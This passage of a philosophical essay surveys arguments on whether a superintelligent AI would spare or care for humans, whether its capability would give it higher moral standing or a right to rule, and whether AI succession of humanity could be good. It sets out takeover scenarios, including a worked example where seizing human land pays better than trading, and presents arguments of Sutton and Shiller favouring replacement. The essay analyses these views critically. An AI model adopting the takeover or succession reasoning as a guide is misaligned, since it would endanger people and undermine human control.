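Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be highly skilled at arranging his life around it, and that this sort of skill matters most for predicting what a powerful system would do.

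Step 4 is also uncertain. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, imagines a superintelligence that considers all its options and decides that the most ethical one is to release a gas that leaves people able to feel only happiness. This system acts on its own view of human interests rather than disregarding them, and people lose control because they have no say.

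### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue against the prediction of indifference without claiming that intelligent beings automatically become ethical. In their view, the usual argument for extinction risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control is about *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that someone else has set.

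Müller and Cannon then apply each meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If intelligence is general, they expect a superintelligent system to be able to reflect on its goals, since humans can. A person raised to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. Anyone who denies that a superintelligence could do the same must claim that it could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised goals. Humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

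Müller and Cannon doubt that a superintelligent system would be so dangerous if its intelligence is instrumental. Programs already play chess and Go at a superhuman level but have no information about anything outside the game, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a program would begin to consider anything beyond the board. They still think instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

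The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. A Go program is harmless because it deals only with a board, and it would still be harmless if it could question its goal. A system that made plans for a company would have to know about money, laws and people, including what people think is right. It could know this without questioning its goal, just as a good poker player can understand what her opponents want without wanting it herself.

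The first half shows that goals may change, but not in which direction. People who reconsider a goal usually judge it by something else they care about, such as their health or their children. A system that cared only about counting sand would have nothing else to judge that goal by. Bostrom also argues that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because if they change, it can expect to stop working toward what it wants now.

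Bostrom lists exceptions, however. An agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a deal, or because it wants to be the kind of agent that feels compassion. He also notes that people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what their goals are. A system with many vague and conflicting goals, as people have, would have more to reflect with than one whose only goal is to count grains of sand. It might reason its way towards concern for humans or away from it. Müller and Cannon therefore give a good reason to be less certain about what a superintelligent AI would want, which makes confident predictions of either indifference or kindness harder to defend.

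### A trillionth of its resources

Christiano argues that humans might survive even if an AI system cared about them only very slightly. In a comment on Soares's post, he estimated that killing humanity would give an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. These differences would be tiny for a system that could expand into space, so even a slight preference for keeping humans alive could outweigh what it would gain by killing them.

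For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. Christiano points out that humanity spends far more than that on things most people hardly care about.

The forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) collects much of Christiano's exchange with Soares. Christiano defines "kindness" as caring about whether existing weak agents get what they want, and measures it by the share of its resources an agent would devote to this. He thinks humans would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources, although they also kill animals when it helps them enough. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings we can observe, so he finds it odd to be confident that AI systems will be at least a million times less kind.

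Humans are a single case, and people might have noticed kindness only because they happen to have it. Christiano accepts that this would be a good objection to predicting that AI systems will like art, but he argues that any species that built a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to kill them. He also notes that developers train AI systems to imitate people and behave kindly, whereas humans evolved kindness without anyone trying to produce it.

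Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to exchange favours and their use of empathy to predict what others would do. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks aliens would be unlikely to share enough of this history to be kind, and AI systems almost certainly wouldn't. Christiano argues instead that if about ten separate things made humans kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and a different kind of mind would probably have some of its own.

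Christiano finds one counterargument persuasive. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were much less intelligent than we are, and it might have removed our kindness if it had kept shaping us as we became smarter. Developers do keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. Christiano agrees that kindness would eventually disappear if it were a serious disadvantage in that training, but he doubts that it usually would be.

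Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and objects mainly to people who put it at 99 per cent. He thinks the likeliest cause of death is a war between AI systems. A delay of a few days to spare humans would hardly matter to a system without rivals, but a system at war could lose a large share of the available resources in that time. A fairly weak system might also kill people to win control, and some systems might kill them out of dislike.

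Even if Christiano is right that slight kindness could save humanity, an AI that gave human interests a trillionth of its attention would still be morally disregarding them. People would survive because sparing them would take few resources.

### What a slightly kind AI would do

Soares agrees that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences *in precisely the right way*, but he doubts that it would. For instance, an AI might grant people wishes, and only the most careful might avoid destroying themselves with them. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

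Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He expects that people who met a young alien civilisation would choose to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship over giving them what they wanted. Similarly, he might pay five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same money could help them develop into creatures that he valued more. So even if helping humans as they are takes almost no resources, an AI might prefer to use those resources to change them into something else.

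Christiano replied that ordinary people trying to help a weaker species would ask it what it wanted, and would try a different plan if the creatures hated the first one. This requires only enough respect for the creatures' stated wishes to avoid doing something they considered as bad as murder, not a perfect theory of what they would want if they were wiser.

Soares answered that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But he moved a little towards Christiano's view, and came to think it somewhat more plausible that an AI with random goals would keep humans alive and reshape them to suit itself. By the end, the two were arguing more about what an AI's caring would lead it to do than about whether it would care at all.

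Oliver Habryka, another participant, thinks even an AI that started out kind might not stay kind. He expects the idea of kindness to break down when a very powerful mind thinks it through. He suspects that, after enough reflection, he would see no reason to favour the beings alive in 2022 over all the beings who could exist instead. An AI might likewise decide to be kind to some idealised version of a human that it could create, and give existing humans no special consideration.

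Christiano pointed out that this amounts to predicting that people, if they thought for long enough, would be willing to replace every existing creature with something better. He doesn't believe humans would lose 99 per cent of their kindness in this way. Nobody has seen a mind reflect for that long, so neither side can offer much direct evidence. Studies of how people and language models treat weaker beings can test only the earlier part of the dispute, about whether kindness arises at all.

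### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In his best-known reply on this subject, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky answers people who think AI systems will leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much energy and material elsewhere. The Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the energy it could collect.

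Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth a little sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would also need a reason to want to give it.

The comparison shows that wealth does not make anyone generous, and it refutes the argument that an AI would spare humans because the solar system is so large. It does not refute Christiano, who argues that an AI might care slightly about humans, not just that sparing them would take few of its resources. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. He says that Arnault could spend 77 dollars on a biscuit if he wanted one, but that almost everything depends on the condition "if he wanted to". He also calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. A system that cared about people could keep them alive even if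 the solar system were much smaller.

Humanity also differs from a stranger who asks Arnault for 77 dollars. Arnault could spend the money in billions of ways and has no particular reason to give it to that stranger. An AI system would have come from human civilisation and learned from it, which Christiano sees as one reason it might develop some attitude to humans in particular, though that attitude could be hostile.

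Others hope that AI systems would be easygoing, each content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure would prevent this. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and he argues that training AI systems to solve such hard problems also makes them tenacious.

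This explains why *some* systems would be ambitious, but a system can work tirelessly on one problem and have no interest in anything else. A tenacious cancer researcher, for example, does not usually try to capture all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's more technical answer is that even a lazy system might build a hard-working one to serve it, and that a system with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that more energy could always advance. That is plausible for goals like calculating the digits of pi, but less so if the system also has goals that limit how it may use energy.

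### Why people don't trade with ants

Even an AI that did not care about humans might treat them well, because it could gain more by paying them than by harming them. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, takes this objection literally and concludes that most people have misunderstood why humans don't trade with them.

Grace lists many jobs that ants could do well, although people assume they have nothing to offer. They could clean the inside of pipes, repair small cracks and check walls for smoke. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around three dollars in sugar, and that they might work for five dollars if they wanted somewhat more than subsistence. A colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a small animal in a few weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that this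 exceeds the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so five dollars a day would be a low price for keeping that floor clean.

So ants could do enough useful work to be worth hiring, but according to Grace, people don't hire them because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell an ant what to do or promise it something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep its side of a deal. Even a simple message would help. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, the ants would get a meal and people would not have to kill them.

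An AI system could explain such an offer to humans, even if they couldn't understand most of its other ideas, whereas people cannot explain an offer to ants. Grace admits that humans might still be less useful to AI systems than ants would be to people, because ants can do many things that people cannot, while AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. But she argues that this need not happen as soon as AI systems become very powerful, so humans might remain useful for a while.

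### When taking pays better than trading

Humans could still have something to sell even if AI systems were better at everything. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of *comparative advantage*, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing every good, provided that its advantage is larger for some goods than for others.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 units of X or 100 units of Y, while a human can make 1 X or 4 Y. The AI gives up one X for each Y it makes, while the human gives up only a quarter of an X. It therefore makes sense for the human to make Y and trade it to the AI for X, at any rate between a quarter of an X and one X per Y.

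If each Y trades for half an X, the human can work for an hour and trade her 4 Y for 2 X, twice as much as she could have made herself. The AI also gains, because it gives only 2 X for the 4 Y, whereas making them itself would have meant producing 4 fewer X.

But the AI can save at most 4 X − 1 X = 3 X for each human hour, because the human will not accept less than the 1 X she can make in an hour without trading.

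Now suppose the AI could produce 10 X, after all its costs, with the land and energy that support the human for that hour.

| What the AI does | Its gain per human hour |
|---|---|
| Trades at half an X per Y | 2 X |
| Trades at the lowest price the human would accept | 3 X |
| Forces the human to work for nothing | 4 X |
| Takes the land and energy for itself | 10 X |

The AI gains 7 X more by taking the land and energy than by making the best possible trade. Even keeping the human as a slave would not be worthwhile. If the land and energy yielded only 2 X, trading at the lowest price would be more profitable than taking them, and the human would be safe as long as she was willing to accept a low price.

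A larger capability gap makes the problem worse in this example. If the AI became ten times as productive at both goods, it would still give up one X to make one Y, so it would still gain at most 3 X from each human hour. But it would probably get more out of the land, so it would gain more by taking it.

Yudkowsky makes the same objection. He accepts Ricardo's law but points out that it assumes both parties continue to exist. The law did not save horses when cars replaced them, because their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could turn the material in a human body into a better trading partner.

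However, an AI also risks losses when it takes things. People may fight back, and other AI systems may object or stop trusting it. In the example, the AI should trade if these losses exceed 7 X an hour. If it respected the human's right to her land, it would be willing to pay up to 10 X an hour to use it. She could move somewhere else and live on the rent, and would be better off than she ever was as a worker. The same productive AI could make her either rich or destitute, depending on whether something prevented it from taking what she owned. Its own goals might prevent this, as might a court that could enforce her rights or a rival strong enough to punish theft.

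Christiano has suggested a way that humans with nothing left to trade might still give an AI a reason to spare them. Humans who had kept control of their AI could simulate other AI systems that falsely believed they had defeated humanity, and reward those that treated people kindly. An AI that really had won might then spare humans in case it was in such a simulation. Habryka finds bargains of this kind more promising than hoping that AI will be kind, but notes that they depend on humans having had some chance of keeping control, because if AI systems were certain to win, no humans would be able to give the reward.

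## Whether greater capability confers higher moral standing or a right to rule

Humans eat animals, experiment on them and clear the land they live on. Many people think this is justified because humans reason, plan and communicate far better than any animal. If they are right, the same argument seems to justify a superintelligent AI in treating humans this way. The AI's goals would determine whether it did so, but whether this would wrong humans is a moral question, as is whether its abilities would give it a right to rule them.

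### The consistency argument

The argument from the treatment of animals runs as follows:

1. Humans may use animals for their own purposes because humans have far greater cognitive abilities.
2. If so, any being with a similar advantage over another may use it in the same way.
3. A superintelligent AI would have a similar advantage over humans.
4. It may therefore use humans for its own purposes.

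Step 2 asks people to apply their own principle consistently. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) make a similar demand in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. Under their Difference Test, anyone who gives one kind of being more moral consideration than another should be able to name a relevant difference between them. They propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so a being's physical makeup matters only if it affects how the being thinks, feels or relates to others. They use the test to defend AI systems that resemble humans, but it also means that humans can't answer the consistency argument by pointing out that the AI is made of silicon.

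The view that every species may favour its own gives humans no moral protection against a stronger party. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a version inspired by Thomas Hobbes, on which humans and alligators owe each other nothing because they have no social contract. On that version, visiting aliens would do no wrong by killing humans for their own benefit, and the same would apply to a superintelligent AI.

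The philosopher Peter Singer rejects step 1. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argues that if greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, it cannot entitle humans to use animals either. He cites Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the lord of other people. Singer thinks similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. On this view, an AI would have no more right to use humans than Newton had. But people can consistently give this answer only if they also stop using animals in most of the ways they now do.

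Many people think that one may sacrifice an animal for a large enough benefit, but not a person. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick noticed that the rule about people might forbid sacrificing a person for anyone's sake, or only for the sake of other *people*. The narrower rule would not protect humans from being sacrificed for a higher kind of being.

Nozick imagined visitors from another planet who go through all the human stages of moral development in childhood, then fourteen more that they cannot explain to us. They claim that these later stages let them see that humans may be sacrificed for them. Nozick did not conclude that they would be right. He pointed out that a later stage may be a decline, since people also have to pass through earlier stages to reach senility.

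### Standing that rises with capacity

The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts that some beings count for more than others. His *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, gives two reasons: the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and without some special explanation we should expect beings with more of them to count for more. He infers that humans count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish. He also accepts that there could be superior beings who count for more than humans, which he finds humbling but not unacceptable.

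As Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Kagan weights each interest by the standing of the being that has it. Suppose a human's interests have a weight of 1 and an AI's have a weight of 5. On this view, if both were in equal pain and there was only enough medicine for one, the AI should get it. But if the human's pain were ten times as bad, the human should get it, because 10 × 1 is more than 1 × 5.

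Even on this view, a superior AI would not be entitled to treat humans however it liked. Kagan thinks animals count for less than people, yet he calls the way people treat animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". By the same reasoning, it would be monstrous for an AI with higher moral status than humans to keep them as people keep chickens.

Agar (2012) reports in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* that Jeff McMahan treats inviolability, the protection against being killed for the benefit of others, as a matter of degree. Most people think it would be permissible to sacrifice a few nuclear power workers if that were the only way to stop a reactor from destroying a town. McMahan concludes that persons are very highly but not absolutely inviolable, and that other beings could be even more so. For example, if we had to save a thousand lives to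 justify sacrificing one human, we might have to save a million human lives to justify sacrificing one such being.

### Personhood as a threshold

Allen Buchanan (2009) doubts that anything could have higher moral standing than persons. On the view he favours, which derives from Immanuel Kant, a person is a being capable of practical reasoning, who can answer to others for what she does and demand the same of them. This capacity is a threshold, so once a being reasons well enough to be a person, reasoning better does not raise its standing. This is why a brilliant judge and a muddled juror count equally. A superintelligent AI would therefore have at most the same standing as they do.

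Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, replies that there are two kinds of threshold:

- Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement makes any difference to standing.
- Above a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but a large enough one does.

A school that teaches Spanish uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two students in the intermediate class may differ considerably in ability, but a student much better than both belongs in the advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans can have equal standing and a far more capable being can still have higher standing.

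Buchanan objects that nobody can say what would qualify a being for the higher class. Agar replies that if humans do not qualify, we should expect them to be unable to describe what they lack. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a famous result in logic, can work through the main steps of its proof. Similarly, anyone who really understood the kind of reasoning that gives a being higher standing could do that reasoning, and would therefore have that standing.

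Agar accepts that humans would be equally unable to describe a higher standing if there were none, so he adds an inductive argument. Rocks have no standing, sheep have some, and persons have more. Since practical reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks there is probably a further step somewhere above us. He compares this with the search for extraterrestrial life, which extrapolates from one inhabited planet, whereas he extrapolates from three observed levels.

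However, different capacities separate his three levels, not increasing amounts of practical reasoning. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can answer for what they do. If each step required a new kind of capacity, the pattern gives little reason to think that more of the same capacity would lead to another level.

Agar also thinks humans should defer to sincere beings who reason much better than they do. He still finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1, but believes it because better mathematicians do. But other mathematicians can check that result, and nobody gains power over anyone else if it is true. A being that announces its superiority, like Nozick's visitors, has an obvious interest in being believed, and humans could not check its reasoning.

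Defenders of the threshold view have to explain why differences in ability matter below the line but not above it. The paper *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that there is no principled way to combine the equality of persons with their superiority over animals. If this is correct, people who want to keep human equality may have to give up human superiority, as Singer recommends, or admit that they drew the line for practical reasons.

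### What lower standing would cost

Agar expects the creation of higher beings to harm humans even if those beings never do anything wrong. At present, doctors may not kill a healthy person to find a cure for others, however valuable the cure would be. Agar considers two explanations for this ban. It may exist because persons are capable of practical reasoning, which would still be true after higher beings arrived, or because persons have the highest moral standing of anyone involved, which would no longer be true.

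He prefers the explanation based on rank, because people find it acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits and to perform lethal experiments on monkeys to help human patients. He adds that monkeys used in research on Parkinson's disease gain no place on the waiting list for the treatment, and that humans used in research for higher beings might likewise get the benefits last. He concludes that it would be wrong to create such beings, because nobody owes them existence, but their needs would take precedence once they existed.

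This argument assumes that the experiments on monkeys are permissible. Singer would reject most of them, and anyone who agrees with him can use the example against the argument, since it may show only how readily the more capable party excuses its own conduct.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that higher moral standing is possible but disagrees with his conclusion. He notes that people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's higher beings always behave correctly. The right comparison is therefore with a world in which humans had treated animals only in justified ways. If morality required humans to compensate animals for any harm, animals in that world might be no worse off for having humans around.

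Douglas also argues that the value of the new lives could outweigh any harm to humans. He imagines a godlike observer of a world with all the present animals but no persons. Adding persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas does not find it obvious that the observer should refrain from adding them.

But the observer belongs to neither group. A company that created beings with a claim to sacrifice humans would impose the risk of being sacrificed on billions of people who had not agreed to it. Creating such beings is easier to justify if they are enhanced humans, as Douglas suggests, because some of the people who bore the risk might then also benefit.

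### Cognitive disability

Anyone who ties moral standing to cognitive ability must explain the standing of humans with severe cognitive disabilities, some of whom may reason less well than some animals. That explanation also affects what a person can claim about the standing of humans compared with a superintelligent AI.

| View | Could an AI stand above humans? | Humans with severe cognitive disabilities |
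|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for similar interests | No, though it might have stronger interests | Equal weight for their interests |
| Standing rises with capacity | Yes | Lower standing in principle |
| One strong threshold at personhood | No | Lower standing if they fall below it and nothing else counts |
| Several weak thresholds | Yes, if it crosses a higher one | The same difficulty at the threshold for personhood |

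Kagan admits that his view has troubling results here, and softens them in two ways. He gives some weight to *modal personhood*, the fact that someone could have been a person even if she is not one now. This would give her higher moral standing than an animal with the same abilities. He also thinks moral rules should suit the agents who have to follow them. People are not good at judging exactly how impaired someone is, and may be unable to treat impaired humans as they treat animals. The best rules might therefore give full standing to everyone except in the most extreme and unmistakable cases.

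He uses the same idea to preserve equality among ordinary adults. People could not reliably sort beings into dozens of ranks, so he expects the best system to have about half a dozen at most, with all ordinary adults in one of them. Kagan allows that better judges could manage more, so this solution depends on human limitations. A superintelligent AI might be able to measure small differences between people accurately, and it is unclear why the best rules for such an agent would treat all humans alike.

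Other philosophers say that people with severe cognitive disabilities have full standing because they belong to humanity. A reader of one of Schwitzgebel's essays takes a related view and objects to ranking altogether, citing the religious idea that humans are made in the image of God. On this account, human dignity comes from an act of creation and not from any ability, so a being with more ability does not have more dignity. But people who hold this view then have to explain why dignity belongs to humans and not to other creatures, or to an AI.

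### Three routes to standing above humans

Schwitzgebel's essay *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), which prompted this objection, describes three ways an entity might come to matter more than a human.

A being might have higher moral standing than humans by having much more of something that already matters, such as the capacity for pleasure, rational thought or friendship. But Schwitzgebel points out that people do not think someone with intense joys and sorrows deserves more consideration than an even-tempered neighbour, or that more productive workers do. If some level is enough for full standing, exceeding it may add nothing. To have higher standing, the being would then need so much more that the difference became one of kind. Alternatively, it might have equal standing but so much more at stake that its interests usually took priority in practice.

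It might also have some capacity that humans lack entirely and cannot imagine. A sea turtle can feel pain but could never understand cryptocurrency, and some things may be as far beyond us. If sea turtles have one of the features that matter for moral standing and humans have two, some future being might have a third. Anyone who thinks only one feature matters, such as pleasure, can dismiss this possibility. Schwitzgebel thinks people who accept several sources of moral standing have no clear reason to believe humans have them all.

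The remaining route depends on how many persons an AI counts as, and does not require it to be better at anything. Equality among persons assumes that one can count them. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI that splits into a hundred copies whenever it wants and later merges some of them back together. It could deserve the consideration due to one person, a hundred, or some number in between, and there may be no correct answer. People might treat it as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others.

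### Beings with far stronger claims

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a *super-patient*, which has superhuman moral standing, from a *super-beneficiary*, which is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. They concentrate on super-beneficiaries because these could have overwhelming claims even if every conscious mind had equal standing. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from others' sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

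They describe nine ways in which digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, including these:

- **Cost of living.** Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. It would then support 120 times as much life.
- **Speed.** A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster could live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.
- **Intensity of pleasure.** A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can do nearly as much for them. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers could build minds without this imbalance.
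- **Cheap preferences.** If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind could want something trivial, such as that there should be at least fourteen stars.
- **Reproduction.** Software copies itself quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the last item does not fit the definition. Reproduction strengthens a group's claims, but it doesn't make any member better at turning resources into well-being. So in a conflict between one human and one digital mind, the size of the group gives neither a stronger claim.

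Large numbers of digital minds could still strain ordinary political principles. If every digital mind received the same basic income as a human, the money would soon run out or the payments would fall below what a human needs to survive. If every digital mind had a vote, they could outvote humans on everything, including who owns what. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules would be fair if humans had the same abilities as digital minds. For instance, if people could copy themselves before an election, the law might require them to share one vote with their copies. A similar rule for digital minds would not discriminate against them.

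On a utilitarian view that counts only pleasure and pain, superior intelligence does not by itself give a being moral standing. A simple mind that felt intense pleasure would matter enormously, even if it could barely plan a day ahead. A system that outplanned every government on Earth would not matter at all for its own sake if it felt nothing.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also distinguish moral standing from capability. Their "human-grade" AI must have a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering as well as humanlike reasoning, so a system that only reasoned well would not qualify. Views that base standing on rationality or agency connect it more closely with capability, and Shulman and Bostrom note that some of these views, including Kagan's, allow for standing without consciousness. But skill at chemistry or computer hacking is not the kind of rationality Kant had in mind.

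Wrongly granting moral standing to an AI system and wrongly denying it could both be serious mistakes. In an essay on whether AI systems can be wronged, Carlsmith likens caring about a system that feels nothing to saving two teddy bears from a fire instead of a child. He also warns that people could be running vast numbers of suffering minds without noticing. A capability gap is poor evidence of which mistake people are making, since a test score measures what a system can do, not whether anything matters to it.

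### Being right and being in charge

A being with high moral standing does not necessarily have authority. A newborn has full moral standing on most views but no right to command anyone. A ship's pilot has authority over the ship's course without counting for more than the passengers. A right to rule therefore needs its own argument. The most obvious one is that a superintelligent AI would govern more competently than humans, so humans ought to obey it.

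In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some people know more than others about what governments should do, but he denies that this alone gives them a right to rule. Similarly, a guest who knows how to arrange your furniture better than you do has no right to move it.

He adds that political power must be justifiable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise enough to rule. A group selected for its education might also have biases that nobody has identified, and these could do more harm than its education does good. Similarly, developers might select an AI system for its excellent forecasts and unknowingly select a tendency to neglect people who rarely appear in its data.

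Joseph Raz gives competence a larger role. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that one party normally has legitimate authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. This is often called the service conception, because on this view authority exists to serve those subject to it.

In the riverside town from the earlier discussion of control, suppose an AI system decides when people should leave their homes. Those who follow its orders stay safe more often than those who judge the river for themselves. On Raz's view, the system could have real authority over evacuation. Its authority has limits, however:

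- It extends only as far as the benefit does. Being right about floods gives the system no authority over how the town spends its taxes.
- It must serve the reasons the residents have. A system that cleared the town because it wanted the land would have no authority over them, however clever it was.
- It does not cover choices that are more important to make for oneself than to make well, such as whom to marry. Raz made this condition explicit in later work.

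Raz also thought that people must be able to know who has authority over them, which is a serious obstacle for superintelligent rulers. Residents who can check flood warnings against the river may still be unable to judge a plan for the next century. Like the eight-year-old heir judging his applicants, they might have no way to tell a ruler that served them from one that only appeared to.

Estlund and Raz disagree most sharply about a system that governs well and can prove it. For Raz, its record may be enough to justify its rule, at least in matters where good results are more important than choosing for oneself. Estlund would still require a justification that reasonable people could accept, and proof of past success may not settle who should choose the goals. Neither would accept that a capability gap alone gives an AI a right to rule.

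### Whether humans may control AI

Writers such as Bostrom and Russell usually assume that humans should have as much control over AI as possible. In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher of technology Sven Nyholm questions whether such control is always good. He notes that self-control is a virtue, but that it is wrong to want complete control over another person. He argues that the more a robot resembles a human, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, if only because of what this would symbolise. If an AI system works more like an extension of its user, controlling it could count as a form of self-control.

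Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if an AI were a person, its creators would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger, as parents owe more to their own children. But parents also restrict what their children do, and a society may restrain an adult who is a danger to others. Humans could therefore justify some control over an AI without claiming that it counts for less than they do. It may be enough that the AI is dangerous and that nobody can yet tell what it wants.

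Another reader of Schwitzgebel's essay goes much further, imagining a mutation that turns cows into brilliant conspirators who might take over the food chain. The reader thinks humans could rightly exterminate the cows to prevent this, and draws the same conclusion about threatening AI systems. The right of self-defence supports part of this argument, since people may defend themselves even against their equals. But extermination is much harder to justify if the cows have done nothing yet, especially since they would have a good complaint against humans.

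### The case for succession

Some people would welcome AI replacing humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued in talks and interviews that this succession is inevitable. He says that no single authority can decide humanity's course, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggests that people regard these beings as humanity's offspring and take pride in them.

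Even if this forecast is correct, that would not make the outcome good or give anyone a duty to help bring it about. Sutton's comparison with children is more of a moral argument, but parents who are proud of their children do not usually accept that the children may take their house while they still live in it. The comparison also assumes that the successors would have lives worth being proud of.

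Derek Shiller offers a moral argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017):

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. It may become possible to design artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives.
3. The Earth's resources would then do more good if they supported those beings instead of humans.
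4. Humans should therefore arrange their own extinction and make room for them.

Replacing humanity would not require violence. People now alive might lose fairly little if they lived out their lives and had no children. Shiller's argument depends on the quality of the new lives, not on a claim that intelligence gives anyone a right to take over. If the successors felt nothing and no other kind of good made their lives worthwhile, replacing humanity would be an enormous loss by Shiller's own standard.

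One reply is that morality requires making people happy but doesn't require creating more happy people. On this view, nobody wrongs a being by failing to create it, so its possible happiness cannot require humans to disappear. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this principle has awkward consequences, such as giving people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of those not yet born. A milder version gives extra weight to people who already exist without ignoring everyone else.

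Shulman and Bostrom also question whether anyone needs to choose between humans and their successors. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. In utilitarian terms, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Since digital minds might create astronomical wealth, the split could also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything. Shiller's argument shows at most that the successors should have most of the resources. It gives little reason to deny humans such a small share, particularly if it might be mistaken.

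Such an agreement would be hard to maintain once humans are heavily outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They compare the protection of humans to society's support for the elderly, the white rhinoceros and the British royal family. But they also ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to agree to an arrangement that favours their designers. People teach their children to respect their elders, but many would object to engineering that respect into a child's genes.

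## Evidence on whether abilities line up on one scale

Pinker treats the general factor as a summary of differences among humans, and Mitchell doubts that a machine good at one skill will be good at others. Researchers can check both claims against test scores, which they now have for hundreds of AI models. But the capability-gap argument depends on comparing humans and AI on the same tests, which is much harder.

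### Extracting a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a single underlying ability, which he called *g*. Researchers who look for such a factor today proceed roughly as follows:

1. They give the same tests to many test takers and rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread.
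2. They calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation.
3. They find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among test takers. This is the first principal component. Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates out the variation that is peculiar to each test.
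4. They look for further components in what remains, and keep those that are larger than random data would produce.

If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5 would give a first component with 55 per cent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a similar share for human data, usually 40 to 60 per cent. The share also depends on the number of tests. Even five unrelated tests would give a first component with 20 per cent of the variance, so a large share from a short list of tests is weaker evidence for a single scale than the same share from a longer list.

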